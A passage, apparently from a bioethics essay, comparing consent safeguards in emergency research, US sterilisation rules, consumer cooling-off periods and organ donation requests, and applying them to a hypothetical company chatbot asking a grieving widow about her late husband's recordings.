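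Hindmarch and colleagues reply that appreciation may be broad enough to include a minimal concern for oneself. They also ask how the indifference Elliott describes differs from low self-esteem, which is common and doesn't remove anyone's capacity. But they concede that the tests probably measure appreciation badly in people with depression. The MacArthur version grew out of American court cases about refusing antipsychotic drugs, where the problem was usually a delusion or a failure to recognise one's illness, so it is better at finding false beliefs than changed feelings. The scoring rules allow a zero when severe depression causes someone not to see a possible benefit, but they give little guidance on how to recognise that.

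The bioethicist Jodi Halpern describes a related failure, in which a strong emotion makes a person so certain about her future that evidence no longer changes her mind. The accountant might be sure that her husband's voice will always hurt as much as it does now. She would fully understand that the company will erase the recordings, and agree because she can't imagine wanting them.

Elliott seems right that a person can pass the tests and still be in no state to decide. But letting assessors reject a choice because the person cares too little about herself would be risky. A father who insists on giving his son a kidney may care little about his own risk, and nobody should call him incapable for that. The difference is that his priorities are settled, while the depressed man's may have changed last month and may change back.

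One way to check is to compare what the person wants now with what she wanted when well, as the psychiatrist Abraham Rudnick proposed for treatment decisions. If the widow said at nine o'clock that she didn't care what happened to the recordings, a capacity test might not detect a problem, but her sister, who watched her copy them to a second drive last week, would know at once that something was wrong. Another way is to wait. In a follow-up study of inpatients who had lacked capacity, those with depression were more likely than those with schizophrenia to have regained it after a month.

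### Asking for less, or asking later

*Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research* (Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit, 2025) describes capacity in an emergency as a spectrum, with no clear line between patients who can consent and those who cannot. Someone in the middle may be able to give what the paper calls "a partially informed consent". The Swedish spoken consent and the Canadian ambulance script were attempts to obtain this. The patient hears a few sentences and can object, and the fuller conversation follows when he is stable.

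A brief exchange like this protects people mainly by letting them refuse. Refusing a trial takes less understanding than joining one, because the patient still gets the usual treatment. That reasoning doesn't apply to refusing treatment itself. Hindmarch and colleagues describe a severely depressed man with treatable respiratory failure who refused treatment and died, although nobody had tried to treat his depression.

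Some researchers doubt that even partial consent is possible. One expert interviewed for *Ethical considerations in prehospital ambulance based research* said that the nearest thing to consent in these circumstances was probably "a gut feeling". *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of paramedic administered fascia iliaca compartment block* describes a British trial of pain relief for broken hips in which paramedics at the scene ask for consent to treatment but not to research. A researcher approaches the patient about follow-up within ten days.

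With deferred consent, researchers enrol and treat the patient first and ask afterwards. The British trial HEAT-PPCI did this with the same two blood thinners that the Swedish researchers were comparing. Only 4 of its 1,829 patients refused when staff asked them the next day to stay in the study. In the Swedish trial, where staff asked first, about 6% refused. At that rate, about 110 of the British patients would have refused. The two countries may differ in other ways, but the British trial probably included many people who would have refused if asked beforehand.

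When doctors ask for consent after treatment has begun, the patient can refuse only further treatment, follow-up or the use of his data. Van den Bos and colleagues interviewed 23 Dutch stroke patients and relatives who had been asked for consent this way. Twenty found it acceptable, although only five knew that the treatment had been chosen at random. A relative who objected said, "What's done is done." She had a point, because later consent cannot make the earlier treatment permissible, so something else has to justify it.

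American regulators banned some kinds of emergency research from 1993 to 1996, according to *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research*. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) then created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement. The exception, set out in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, applies only if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients' condition prevents them from consenting. In addition, researchers must be unable to get consent from a representative before treatment has to start, and the treatment must offer the patients themselves a prospect of direct benefit.

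A review board must approve the study, with the agreement of a doctor who has no part in it. The researchers must consult the communities that the patients will come from and announce their plans publicly. During the emergency, they must try to reach a legal representative or, failing that, a relative who can object. They must tell the patient or the family about the study as soon as they can, and anyone may then leave it without penalty.

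These safeguards can be slow and expensive. Casey, Semler and colleagues (2025), in *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, report that consultation and public notice can take up to three years and $50,000 per site, and that researchers registered only 41 trials under the exception in its first twenty years. They want more trials to use a separate waiver for minimal-risk research. One such trial compared two common ways of giving oxygen before doctors insert a breathing tube in critically ill patients. It enrolled its first patient less than six months after the researchers finished the plan. In that trial, one method halved the risk of dangerously low oxygen.

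That is a serious argument, since patients would otherwise have kept getting the worse method wherever it was their hospital's habit. It also depends on both treatments being ones patients would have received anyway. Review board members are warier than researchers of leaving consent until later. Gobat and colleagues describe a survey in which 43% of researchers but only 8% of board members accepted deferred consent for a hypothetical low-risk trial.

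### What an AI's request would usually lack

Emergency researchers can justify acting on poor consent, or without consent, because waiting would deprive the patient of the chance of treatment, the treatment may help that same patient, and people outside the study have checked the plan. None of these justifications applies to the company that writes to the widow at nine o'clock.

The widow can wait a month without losing the recordings. The company could set its own deadline, but the American exception requires researchers to base the time limit for treatment on scientific evidence, and the end of a special offer almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The likeness might comfort her, but erasing the originals or sending her messages to partner firms would not. No independent board has examined the offer. The exception is also limited to people who can't answer. The widow can, so it doesn't justify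 accepting a bad answer now when the company could get a better one later.

An AI's request could occasionally meet all three conditions. Suppose a hospital's system calls a woman whose husband has just had a stroke. The doctors can remove the clot, but they want to know within ten minutes whether he would refuse. The procedure is irreversible and she is terrified, but calling her is right. Leaving her out of the decision would wrong her far more than calling, and the doctors can proceed in his interests if she doesn't answer.

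Asking in two stages could also help the widow, provided the first request covered only what could not wait. Suppose her husband's phone contract ends at midnight and his voicemails will disappear with it. An AI agent could reasonably ask her that morning whether to save a copy. She may barely take in the question, but her consent is sufficient because she can delete the copy later. The agent should not ask about erasing the recordings until she has slept and her sister is there.

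## Sterilisation and the 30-day wait

For more than forty years, American law has forbidden hospitals to take consent at certain moments for sterilisation paid for with federal money, and has made people wait between consenting and having the operation. Most of that money comes through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In women, the operation usually closes or removes the fallopian tubes, and surgeons cannot reliably reverse it. The rule is old enough, and applies to enough people, for researchers to have studied what harm a compulsory wait does and whom it helps.

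### From the Relf sisters to a federal rule

Indiana passed the first US sterilisation law in 1907, and other states followed. State institutions eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people with disabilities whom officials considered unfit to have children, according to the National Health Law Program's *Information Collection Request on Consent for Sterilization Form* (2022), a letter to the US health secretary from the advocacy group and dozens of other organisations. Those laws did not require consent. In later cases there was often a signature, but it was weak evidence of consent.

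In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilisation of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a form with an X. Staff had told her that the girls were getting a birth control shot that would wear off, as the health economist Liana Woskie and the political scientist Kimberly Turner recount in The Laconia Daily Sun. The lawsuit that followed, *Relf v Weinberger*, revealed in 1974 that federally funded clinics were sterilising between 100,000 and 150,000 people a year. The court found strong evidence that federal money had paid to sterilise children and people legally unable to consent, and that staff often presented the operation as a condition of keeping welfare payments, though it did not find that clinics had coerced everyone they sterilised.

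Hospitals also took consent from women in labour. In Los Angeles, ten Mexican American women sued a county hospital, and several said that staff had pressed them to sign between contractions. The judge ruled against them in 1978. He blamed a breakdown in communication and thought the doctors had believed that the women agreed. Even if he was right, the women had still been sterilised, and a ban on asking during labour would have protected them without anyone having to prove what a doctor believed or how much a patient understood.

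The first federal rules, in 1974, required a 72-hour wait before sterilisation. New York City's public hospitals adopted a 30-day wait the following year, after a campaign by doctors and activists, and federal officials extended the national wait to 30 days in 1978.

### What the rule requires

The federal rule is 42 CFR part 50, subpart B, and Medicaid has a nearly identical version. The rule's *Informed consent requirement* forbids taking consent while the person is in labour or childbirth, while she is seeking or having an abortion, or while alcohol or another substance is affecting her awareness. Labour and intoxication soon pass. A woman seeking an abortion may be thinking clearly, but she depends on the people asking for her consent. Before abortion became legal nationwide in 1973, some hospitals would agree to one only if the woman also accepted sterilisation.

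At any other time, someone must explain the operation aloud. The Medicaid version of *Informed consent*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the explanation to cover the risks, the benefits, other methods of birth control, the 30-day delay and the fact that the operation is considered irreversible. The patient may have a witness of her choice in the room, and an interpreter if she needs one. The hospital must also follow any state rules on consent, except those that require a spouse's agreement.

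The required form, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), opens with a notice that a person who refuses sterilisation will not lose any federally funded benefits. This addresses the threat in the Relf case. The patient then declares that she understands the operation "must be considered permanent and not reversible", that she has rejected temporary methods, and that she can change her mind at any time.

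The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* requires the patient to be at least 21 when she signs the consent form. The surgeon may operate between 30 and 180 days later. If she gives birth prematurely or needs emergency abdominal surgery, the minimum wait is 72 hours, but for a premature birth she must have signed at least 30 days before her due date.

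Many women want the operation straight after giving birth, while they are still in hospital. A pregnancy lasts about 280 days by the usual count. If a woman signs before about week 14, her form will expire before her due date, and if she signs after about week 35, the 30 days will not have passed by then. The exception for premature births can, oddly, favour a shorter wait. If a woman signs 32 days before she is due and the baby comes four weeks early, she has waited only four days but can have the operation. If the baby comes ten days early, she has waited 22 days, but doctors don't usually call a birth at that stage premature, so she may have to go home without it.

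Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consent form requirements*, the patient, any interpreter, the person who takes the consent and the surgeon must all sign. The person who takes the consent certifies that they explained the requirements, told the patient she would not lose benefits by refusing, and thought she seemed competent and willing. The surgeon must repeat the explanation and the assurance shortly before operating and certify the same things. This gives the patient a second chance to say no, though for a new mother it may come only hours after labour. Nobody who certifies her consent has to be independent of the hospital. The National Health Law Program objects that interpreters have to vouch for the patient's understanding, although their professional code lets them vouch only for the accuracy of the interpreting.

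CelestAI needed a person to say yes only once, and that consent never expired. Under the federal rule, consent lapses after 180 days, and the patient can withdraw it at any time before the operation without giving a reason. But the rule doesn't stop a doctor from raising the subject again at every appointment after a patient refuses.

The rule is also strict about paperwork. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), informed consent "does not exist" unless the form meets all the requirements. A hospital that operates without a valid form risks not being paid, so a missing date can stop an operation that a woman has wanted for years.

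### What the wait costs

*Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (2023) examined the records of 43,915 patients at four sites in four states. Of those with Medicaid or private insurance, 3,013 had sterilisation recorded as their plan for contraception when they left hospital after giving birth. By then, 70.8% of the 937 with private insurance had already had the operation, compared with 52.8% of the 2,076 with Medicaid.

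The wait accounts for only part of this gap. In the raw figures, the odds of having the operation were about 2.2 times higher for privately insured patients. Adjusting for age, type of delivery, prenatal care and several other factors reduced this to about 1.5 times higher. Of the 980 Medicaid patients who went home without the operation, 42.2% had a valid form. Something other than the wait stopped them, perhaps a shortage of staff or operating rooms, which also affects privately insured patients.

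But the adjusted figure may understate the rule's harm. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* explains that a Medicaid patient can have the operation before leaving hospital only if she signed the consent form during prenatal care. Women who see a doctor late or rarely in pregnancy are the least likely to have signed in time. By adjusting for prenatal care, the cohort study may have removed some of the rule's effect on them.

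Some of these women soon become pregnant again. Doctors who favour reform have estimated that barriers created by the Medicaid policy leave about 62,000 requests unfulfilled each year, leading to 10,000 abortions and 19,000 unintended births in the following year, at a public cost of $215 million. That may be too high if many of the operations would not have happened even without the barriers, as the figure for valid forms suggests. But the estimate predates the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, and in some states a woman now has little choice but to continue an unintended pregnancy.

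The 30-day wait may not leave everything as it was, even though people usually think of waiting as cautious for that reason. A woman who misses her operation and has a fourth child has also had something permanent happen to her without her consent.

### Who changes their mind

*Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception* (2025) reports interviews with 56 patients who were subject to the wait because of their insurance or the state they lived in. Some valued it as protection against regret and pressure, and as time to decide for themselves. Others resented the interference, and some complained that it had raised unwanted doubts. Patients who liked the wait had commonly changed their minds about sterilisation, while those who disliked it had mostly still wanted the operation and often had not got it.

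An effective waiting period would look roughly like this, since it helps people who reconsider but burdens people who don't. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who has decided against an operation has good reason to be pleased that she didn't have it. Still, it is hard to accept that patients have already made up their minds and so 30 days can make no difference.

Foley (2018), in *Women's Decision-Making for Postpartum Sterilization*, interviewed 25 women, 15 with Medicaid and 10 with private insurance. Most had reached their decision over the course of their reproductive lives. Most also thought the consent form might help other women but had not affected, or would not have affected, their own choice. All 25 had gone through with the operation, so the study could not include women who changed their minds during the 30-day wait.

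Regret often develops long after a 30-day wait has ended. In a large American study that followed women for up to 14 years, Susan Hillis and colleagues estimated in 1999 that about 20% of those sterilised at 30 or younger would later express regret, compared with 6% of older women. A woman sterilised at 24 may divorce and, ten years later, want children with a new partner. That possibility seems a better reason to counsel young patients carefully than to impose a wait of any particular length.

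Woskie and Turner studied the rule's national effect by comparing American sterilisation rates with those in countries that had followed similar trends. The rate in the United States rose from about 5% of women in 1970 to about 13% in 1975. The increase paused after the Relf ruling and the new consent rules, then resumed, and by 1990 nearly one in four married women aged 15 to 49 had been sterilised. The first national decline since the 1960s came after 1992, when insurers began paying hospitals a fixed sum for each birth. Hospitals sent women home sooner, often after a single night, which left less time for the operation.

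These figures show how much an administrative change can affect what looks like a personal choice. They are weaker evidence of whether the consent rules worked, because the rules were meant to stop forced sterilisation, not to make sterilisation rare. Coercion could have fallen sharply while the total rose. The study offers no sign of such a fall, since it found no meaningful shift among younger Black women in the South, the group most at risk. But national rates include both willing patients and those who were threatened, with no way to separate them.

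Evidence from gun laws suggests that waiting periods work better when people act on impulse. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in 2017 that US state laws delaying handgun purchases by a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. Rage and despair may pass in a few days, but people who want no more children have usually felt that way for longer. On the morning of her husband's death, the accountant is closer to a handgun buyer acting on impulse, because she hadn't thought about selling or erasing his recordings until the chatbot wrote to her.

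### Whether to shorten it

The Hastings Center's *After Roe* reports on an essay that calls the wait "clinically and ethically unjustifiable". The essay argues that the policy has contributed to structural injustice and does little to help patients and doctors make good shared decisions. Critics also say that nobody has shown 30 days to be better than ten or fifty, and that privately insured women usually don't have to wait.

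The Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access's *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process* (2023) asked the government to cut the wait to 72 hours, the length set in 1974. It also proposed lowering the minimum age to 18, keeping consent forms valid for a year, and letting women consent when they are seeking an abortion. It argued that the ban on consent at that time adds to the stigma of abortion and makes sterilisation harder to get for these women than for women giving birth. As of June 2026 the government had adopted none of these changes.

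Defenders of the rule reply that coercion has not ended. The National Health Law Program cites a California audit that found at least 39 of 144 sterilisations of women in prison lacked lawful consent. It also cites judges in Tennessee and Oklahoma who offered people with drug problems shorter sentences if they were sterilised, and prosecutors in Nashville who included sterilisation in plea deals. The Latina Institute describes the rule as a much-needed protection, especially for women of colour. In Penn Today's *HHS considering changes to sterilization consent process*, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts says that laws denying families extra benefits when someone on welfare becomes pregnant are part of a wider tendency to devalue some people's childbearing.

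The two sides overlap more than this suggests. The Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access signed the 2022 letter that supported keeping the consent form, and a lawyer from the National Health Law Program sat on the working group behind the coalition's 2023 proposals. Both sides want a form that people can read. People need about nine years of schooling to read the current one. In a trial described in the letter, a simpler version helped participants better understand that the operation is permanent, and 94% of them preferred it.

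The recent abuses are good evidence that people still need protection, but they don't show that a month's wait provides it. A prisoner whose sentence depends on the operation is under the same pressure on day thirty as on day one. The wait is most useful against pressure that fades, such as labour pains, sedation or a persuasive doctor, and the ban on asking during labour already addresses the worst of this pressure with almost no downside. The promise about benefits, an independent witness, and punishment for those who make threats are more relevant when the threats last.

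The rule also uses both ways of identifying vulnerable people described earlier. The moments when consent is barred depend on what is happening to a person that day. The wait depends mainly on who pays for the operation, so it treats millions of people with Medicaid as needing protection for as long as they are enrolled. The reason is historical, as clinics used to threaten people with the loss of public benefits. But a woman who has wanted the operation for six years must wait as long as one whose doctor suggested it yesterday.

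A shorter wait with better information would probably serve most patients better. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* reports a randomised trial of a website for pregnant women with Medicaid. Compared with usual care alone, the website raised their scores on a knowledge test by 20.8 percentage points and modestly reduced how conflicted they felt about the decision. The wait could also come before consent. A UN committee on discrimination against women recommended that the Czech Republic set a wait of at least seven days between explaining sterilisation to a woman and taking her consent. This order has an advantage over the American one because she can think before signing and doesn't have to go back on her word to say no.

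### Cancelling afterwards

Cooling-off periods for shoppers usually come after the sale. In the United States, an FTC rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many purchases made at home from a visiting salesperson. The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online, by telephone or on the doorstep, and adds up to a year if the seller failed to tell them about this right.

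| | US sterilisation rule | US doorstep sales | EU distance and doorstep sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reconsider | 30 days | Three business days | 14 days |
| When it runs | Before the operation | After the sale | After the contract or, for goods, after delivery |
| If the person does nothing | No operation | The sale stands | The contract stands |
| Whether the person can give it up | No, though some emergencies shorten it | Only in a personal emergency | Yes, for some services and digital content that start at once |

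The third row matters because people seldom use cancellation rights. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer a cooling-off period and reported in 2014 that their customers hardly ever cancelled. Most of those customers may have been satisfied, but some would have missed the notice, meant to cancel and let the deadline pass, or grown attached to what they had bought. People return a lot of clothing bought online, where they expect to return things and the seller encloses a label, so the effort required probably makes a large difference. A person in acute grief, who may leave her post unopened for a fortnight, is badly placed to make that effort.

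Suppose 100 people in distress agree to something they can cancel, and a week later 40 of them no longer want it. If only 10 of the 40 cancel, the other 30 remain bound. If the act instead requires a second yes after a week, all 40 are safe even if they do nothing. But if six of the 60 who still want it forget to confirm, they miss out, at least for a time. For a woman who wants to be sterilised after giving birth, missing out could mean another pregnancy, while someone who still wants a likeness of her husband can confirm the following week and loses very little.

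The EU rule also has a gap that could leave the widow unprotected. For many services, a consumer loses the right to withdraw once the company has finished the work, provided that she asked it to begin at once and acknowledged that she would lose this right. A company could put that request in a second box beside "I agree" and erase the recordings the same afternoon. In the United States, the doorstep rule would give her three days to cancel a purchase from a salesman in her home, but it doesn't cover sales made entirely online.

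## Organ donation requests to bereaved families

A 30-day wait or a right to cancel would not help a family that a hospital has just asked for a dead relative's organs. Many donors die in intensive care from brain death, the permanent loss of all brain function after an injury, a haemorrhage or a lack of oxygen. The person has died, but a ventilator keeps oxygen in the blood and the heart keeps beating, so the organs stay usable for a while. Staff therefore have to ask within hours or days of the family receiving devastating news.

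Many people die without leaving a record of whether they wanted to donate their organs. Opt-out laws presume that people agree to donate unless they objected, but doctors in most countries with such laws still consult the family. Mihály, Smudla and colleagues surveyed 34 countries for *Approaching the Families of Potential Deceased Organ Donors* (2023). In 21 of them, all with opt-out or mixed systems, donation does not go ahead if the family objects, even if the dead person never objected in writing.

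A family's consent to organ donation becomes final when the surgeon makes the first cut, and a refusal does soon after staff switch off the ventilator, because the organs fail. The widow who turns down the company can still say yes months later, because she keeps her husband's recordings. Hospitals therefore have a reason to ask again after a refusal that the company's chatbot lacks.

### When to ask

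Specialists have long advised staff to tell the family about the death first and raise donation in a later conversation. They call this decoupling, and most of the countries that Mihály and colleagues surveyed prefer it. The reasoning is that people can't consider giving away the organs of someone they still believe is alive.

*Organ Donation in Switzerland* (Weiss, Coslovsky and colleagues, 2014) reports a German analysis, often cited in this debate, of 6,617 requests made between 2009 and 2011. In that analysis, 52% of families agreed when staff asked before testing for brain death, 73% when staff asked during the tests, and 63% when staff asked while telling the family that the patient was brain-dead. These figures suggest that asking before the tests is a mistake, but they support decoupling only in part, because families who were asked as they received the news agreed more often than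 those asked before the tests. In Weiss and colleagues' own Swiss data, 53% of families agreed when staff asked before declaring brain death and 47% when they asked afterwards. With only 266 families, that difference could easily be chance, and the German and Swiss data also divide the timing differently.

None of this shows that the timing changed anyone's mind, because staff don't choose the moment at random. A family that brings up donation itself tends to get an early conversation and is probably willing. A family that makes its opposition plain at the bedside may be recorded as an early refusal, and doctors may then never test for brain death, so it can't appear among the later requests. Suppose 55 families in every 100 will agree whenever staff ask, and 20 of the other 45 make their refusal clear before the tests. Of the remaining 80 families, 55 agree, which is 69%, even though nobody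 has changed their mind.

Official German statistics have a similar problem. *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* gives a refusal rate of just under 19% among 1,280 potential donors in 2021, but that count includes only people whom doctors had already found to be brain-dead. It leaves out cases where doctors never did the tests because the family had already refused.

López, Soria-Oliver and colleagues (2018), in *An Integrated Psychosocial Model of Relatives' Decision About Deceased Organ Donation (IMROD)*, review the wider research and find it inconsistent. Many studies link decoupling to higher consent, some find no link, and a few find more consent when staff raise donation before declaring death. They conclude that what matters is whether the relatives have accepted the death, which seems right. A wife who has watched her husband decline for two weeks may have accepted his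 death before the tests confirm it, while parents whose child was healthy the day before may still not have accepted the death hours after the tests.

Staff can also believe they have left a gap between the news and the donation request when the family noticed none. De Groot, van Hoek and colleagues (2016), in *Request for organ donation without donor registration*, heard from 24 Dutch relatives of brain-dead patients who had not registered a wish. Doctors at the two hospitals said they normally separated the news from the request, a practice called decoupling, but none of these relatives remembered it. One woman recalled the two coming "all in the one sentence I think it was". Grief may have blurred her memory, but a pause that a family doesn't notice can't have given them much time to think.

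Decoupling would be worth doing even if it had no effect on consent rates, because it lets families hear about a death without wondering whether the doctor is leading up to a request.

### Going back after a refusal

England and Spain both have opt-out laws, but staff respond differently when a family says no. In *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, Rees, Mclaughlin and colleagues (2024) compared the two countries' official documents and checked them with people who work in each system.

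| | England | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Families agreeing, 2022 | 65% | 84% |
| What staff ask about | The dead person's last known decision | The dead person's willingness to help others |
| After a refusal | Staff record the reasons and accept it | Staff explore the reasons, suggest more thought and may return |
| Support from the specialist after a refusal | Stops | Continues |
| Time taken to get consent | Hours to days | About 30 minutes on average |
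| Consent form | Seven pages | One or two pages |

When a family refuses donation, a Spanish transplant coordinator (the hospital specialist who arranges it) tells them that staff respect the decision but that the family should think it over more slowly, without the coordinator in the room. The coordinator corrects misunderstandings and may approach the family "as often as necessary". Coordinators can also appeal to courage and generosity, or argue that "you are likely to need an organ at some point in your life", which, taken literally, is untrue of most people. Under English guidance, the specialist nurse should stay impartial, and nurses frequently remind families that they can still withdraw.

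Factors other than persistence could help explain the gap of 19 percentage points. Spain has more intensive care beds, can admit dying patients to them purely for donation, and has run its programme for more than forty years. Its high consent rate has also slipped in Catalonia, from 85.2% in 2015 to 73.8% in 2024, according to *Organ donation*, a study connected with a project in Barcelona. Spanish hospitals also differ in how hard they press. Hospital Sant Pau's *Algoritmo de la guía de entrevista familiar de solicitud de consentimiento*, a guide the Barcelona hospital used from 2011 to 2015, advises staff not to prolong the request. It advises them to withdraw, say where the family can find them, and make contact when the family asks, "no antes" (not before).

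Rees and colleagues compared documents, so they can't show how often families change a no to a yes after a second conversation. Other evidence suggests that families usually keep to their first answer. In *The process of organ donation and its effect on consent*, an American study of 827 cases, the family's initial response was the best predictor of its final decision.

Some people in the field expect more from persuasion. *Improving relatives' consent to organ donation*, an editorial by an executive of a Texas organ agency, cites a study in which 57% of families were inclined to donate, 17% were unsure and 25% were against it. The editorial aims to "convert" many of the unsure families and some of the opposed ones, and says consent could reach 80% in the right circumstances. If every unsure family agreed, consent would reach only 74%, so about a quarter of the opposed families would also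 have to change their minds. The 80% figure is a target and provides little evidence of how many refusals staff actually reverse.

*Family Refusal to Consent Donation*, a Spanish study covering interviews with 601 families over ten years, found that refusal was more likely where staff had held more interviews with the family. This does not show that repeated interviews made families more likely to refuse, because coordinators stop when a family agrees and go back when it hesitates. Reluctant families would therefore have more interviews even if the extra ones did no harm.

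### Pressure, silence and regret

Some relatives felt that staff were after the organs. The Dutch woman who heard everything in one sentence objected that her husband's lungs must be black from smoking, and staff told her it was "rather silly" because they could use even those. She remembered thinking, "Snatch it all away!" *The obstacles to organ donation following brain death in Iran* (Abbasi, Yoosefi Lebni and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of 20 relatives who had refused donation said it was the only thing the staff had wanted from the family.

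Another of the Iranian relatives had the opposite complaint. The hospital had asked only once, which made it seem not to care much, and the family might have agreed "if they had been more persistent". Taking the first no as final risks losing consent that a family would have given later. But people's accounts of what would have changed their minds are guesses, even when sincere, and the same person also explained the refusal by saying that other relatives had suffered brain death and none had donated. A second request might not have overcome that reason.

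De Groot, Vernooij-Dassen and colleagues (2014) held discussions with 32 Dutch doctors, nurses and coordinators for *Intensive care staff, the donation request and relatives' satisfaction with the decision*. These staff rarely asked families why they had refused donation or invited them to reconsider. One nurse said the conversation ended with the refusal nine or even ten times out of ten. Doctors were afraid of adding to the family's pain. They also knew little about whether families regretted refusing, because these families got less aftercare and nobody asked them.

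De Groot and colleagues cite unpublished Dutch data in which 11 of 57 relatives who had refused donation (19%) had doubts or regrets. In the 2016 interviews, hardly anyone who had refused used the word regret, yet half said afterwards that donation could have been an option. Two were sorry they had refused because of a family disagreement, even though they knew the dead person would have wanted to donate. *Decision making on organ donation*, which draws on a wider set of Dutch interviews, also reports that nearly everyone denied regret, but half of the refusing families no longer stood by their decision.

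Families who agree also have regrets, though the regrets staff heard about were mostly over the length of the procedure. A coordinator recalled relatives saying they probably wouldn't have agreed if they had known how long it would take. Staff could fix this failure of disclosure by telling families at the start.

*Randomised, Double Blind, Controlled Trial of the Provision of Information* cites earlier studies which found that families who decline donation are more likely than those who consent to question their decision months or years later. The comparison is weak because few families who refuse take part in research. A survey by DonateLife (2021), Australia's national donation programme, received replies from 405 relatives who had agreed to donation but only 24 who had refused. Relatives who refused and chose to reply may be those still troubled by the decision or those most comfortable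 with it. Regret among families who refused also doesn't show how they would have felt if a coordinator had talked them into consenting.

### When a second request is fair

The case for asking a family again is strongest when they gave their first answer to end the conversation. The mother of a dying girl told de Groot's team that saying no quickly meant "you do not have to mull over it any more" and let her go back to being with her daughter. She had hardly considered donation, so her no didn't reflect a settled view.

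But exhausted people can also say yes to end a conversation, and each further visit gives them another reason to. If shock makes a first no unreliable, a first yes is unreliable too. A coordinator who reopens only the refusals will correct some mistaken refusals but no mistaken agreements. The English practice of reminding families that they can withdraw addresses mistaken agreements, and a fair system would check for both kinds of mistake. Some people will die without a transplant, which is a strong reason to ask, but their need doesn't make a worn-down family's agreement more voluntary.

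Whoever asks again should be able to say what has changed since the last request. A family's reasons for declining can show what kind of change would matter. In an earlier round of the Australian survey, DonateLife's *National Study of Family Experiences* (2021), 23% of families who declined said they hadn't known what their relative wanted. If the patient's brother arrives and remembers a conversation about donation, staff have good reason to raise the matter again. Another 20% were honouring a wish not to donate, so there was no reason to ask again. The largest group, 43%, felt that their relative had been through enough or didn't want the surgery done to them. Some of these families might have been reassured by hearing how surgeons treat the body, but a family can understand that and still not want the surgery.

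A new option also counts as a change. Some Dutch families refused because the procedure was long, or because they wanted to be there when the heart stopped. Donation after the heart has stopped might have met both objections, but in the cases de Groot's team examined, nobody offered it to the families who refused. Going back to tell them about it would have been a different request. The passing of an hour counts as a change only if something happened in that hour, such as a daughter arriving or a father seeing the brain scan and accepting that his son was dead.

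The Sant Pau guide leaves it to the family to reopen the question. This protects people who have decided but fails those who, like the Iranian relative, are waiting for the hospital to ask again. Staff could avoid most of this problem when the family refuses by saying how long it has to change its mind and asking whether it would accept one more conversation at four o'clock. If the family declines, the matter is closed unless the family raises it.

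A family should not lose support by refusing. If the specialist nurse leaves after a no, as the English arrangements allow, a frightened son who wants her to stay has a reason to say yes that has nothing to do with donation. Spain presses families harder but does better on this point, because the coordinator keeps supporting the family after a refusal. A hospital could check its own practice by comparing how long staff spend with families after a yes and after a no, and what share of each group gets a call a month later.

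By these standards, a second conversation will often be fair if the family refused in a hurry, but a third is very hard to defend if the requester has nothing new to say.

### Keeping care and requests apart

A family has to trust that doctors stopped treatment because it could no longer help, not because somebody wanted the organs. Hospitals therefore try to have someone who is not treating the patient make the request. In England, only specialist staff may approach the family about donation. Spanish guidance recommends that the person who raises donation not be the one who discussed the likelihood of death, although a coordinator may also work as an intensive care doctor. In the Dutch hospitals, the treating doctor usually made the request, and staff seldom called in the coordinator after a refusal. As a result, many families who refused never met the person best able to answer their questions.

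*Improving organ donation rates by modifying the family approach process*, a study of 1,137 potential donors in the United States, found that 69% of families agreed when the organ agency's representative raised the subject, compared with 49% when hospital staff did. But hospital staff may have raised it in the more hurried or awkward cases. López and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found no difference in consent when the clinical team and a donation specialist asked together. They think the evidence supports no general rule about who should ask. The better argument for keeping the request separate from the clinical team is that it protects the patient's care, and the family's confidence in that care, from any interest in whether the family agrees. The requester still isn't neutral, because a coordinator's job is to arrange donations.

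An AI can merge the two roles without anyone noticing. Suppose a companion app comforts the widow at three in the morning and asks for the recordings at nine. It has acted as both nurse and requester, and it makes the request with access to everything she told it in the night. Giving the two functions different names would not separate them if they shared the same log. To separate them, the company would have to stop the comforting system from making requests or passing on what she said, and keep it available whatever she answered.

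Bereaved people who talk to a chatbot may also say yes or no just to make it stop, so the same standards for asking again apply. Hospital staff, however, are restrained by their own discomfort. A Dutch doctor described donation as "the most difficult question at the most difficult moment", and another feared seeming like "some sort of body snatcher". That discomfort probably makes staff give up too soon with some families, but it also protects others. A chatbot feels no embarrassment and has no shift to finish. The hospital also has to stop asking when the organs are no longer usable, whereas a company could go on for years, long enough for a tiny chance of agreement at each request to become a large chance overall. The chatbot's designers or the law therefore have to set a limit in advance.

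A company could too easily meet the test of change by introducing a discount or a deadline. The test should count only changes in the widow's circumstances or understanding that the company did not engineer. Even then, the company has little excuse for approaching her again, since it can tell her once how to get in touch and let her decide whether to do so.

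## Assisted dying: who may raise it and how often the person must ask

Hospital staff have to raise organ donation themselves, because few grieving families would think of it in time. By contrast, laws on assisted dying usually allow a doctor to help an eligible adult to die only if that person requests it, and in many places the person has to ask more than once. CelestAI could ignore any number of refusals and act on a single yes, whereas under a rule of repeated requests the person can stop the process by refusing once or by staying silent.

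### How often the person must ask

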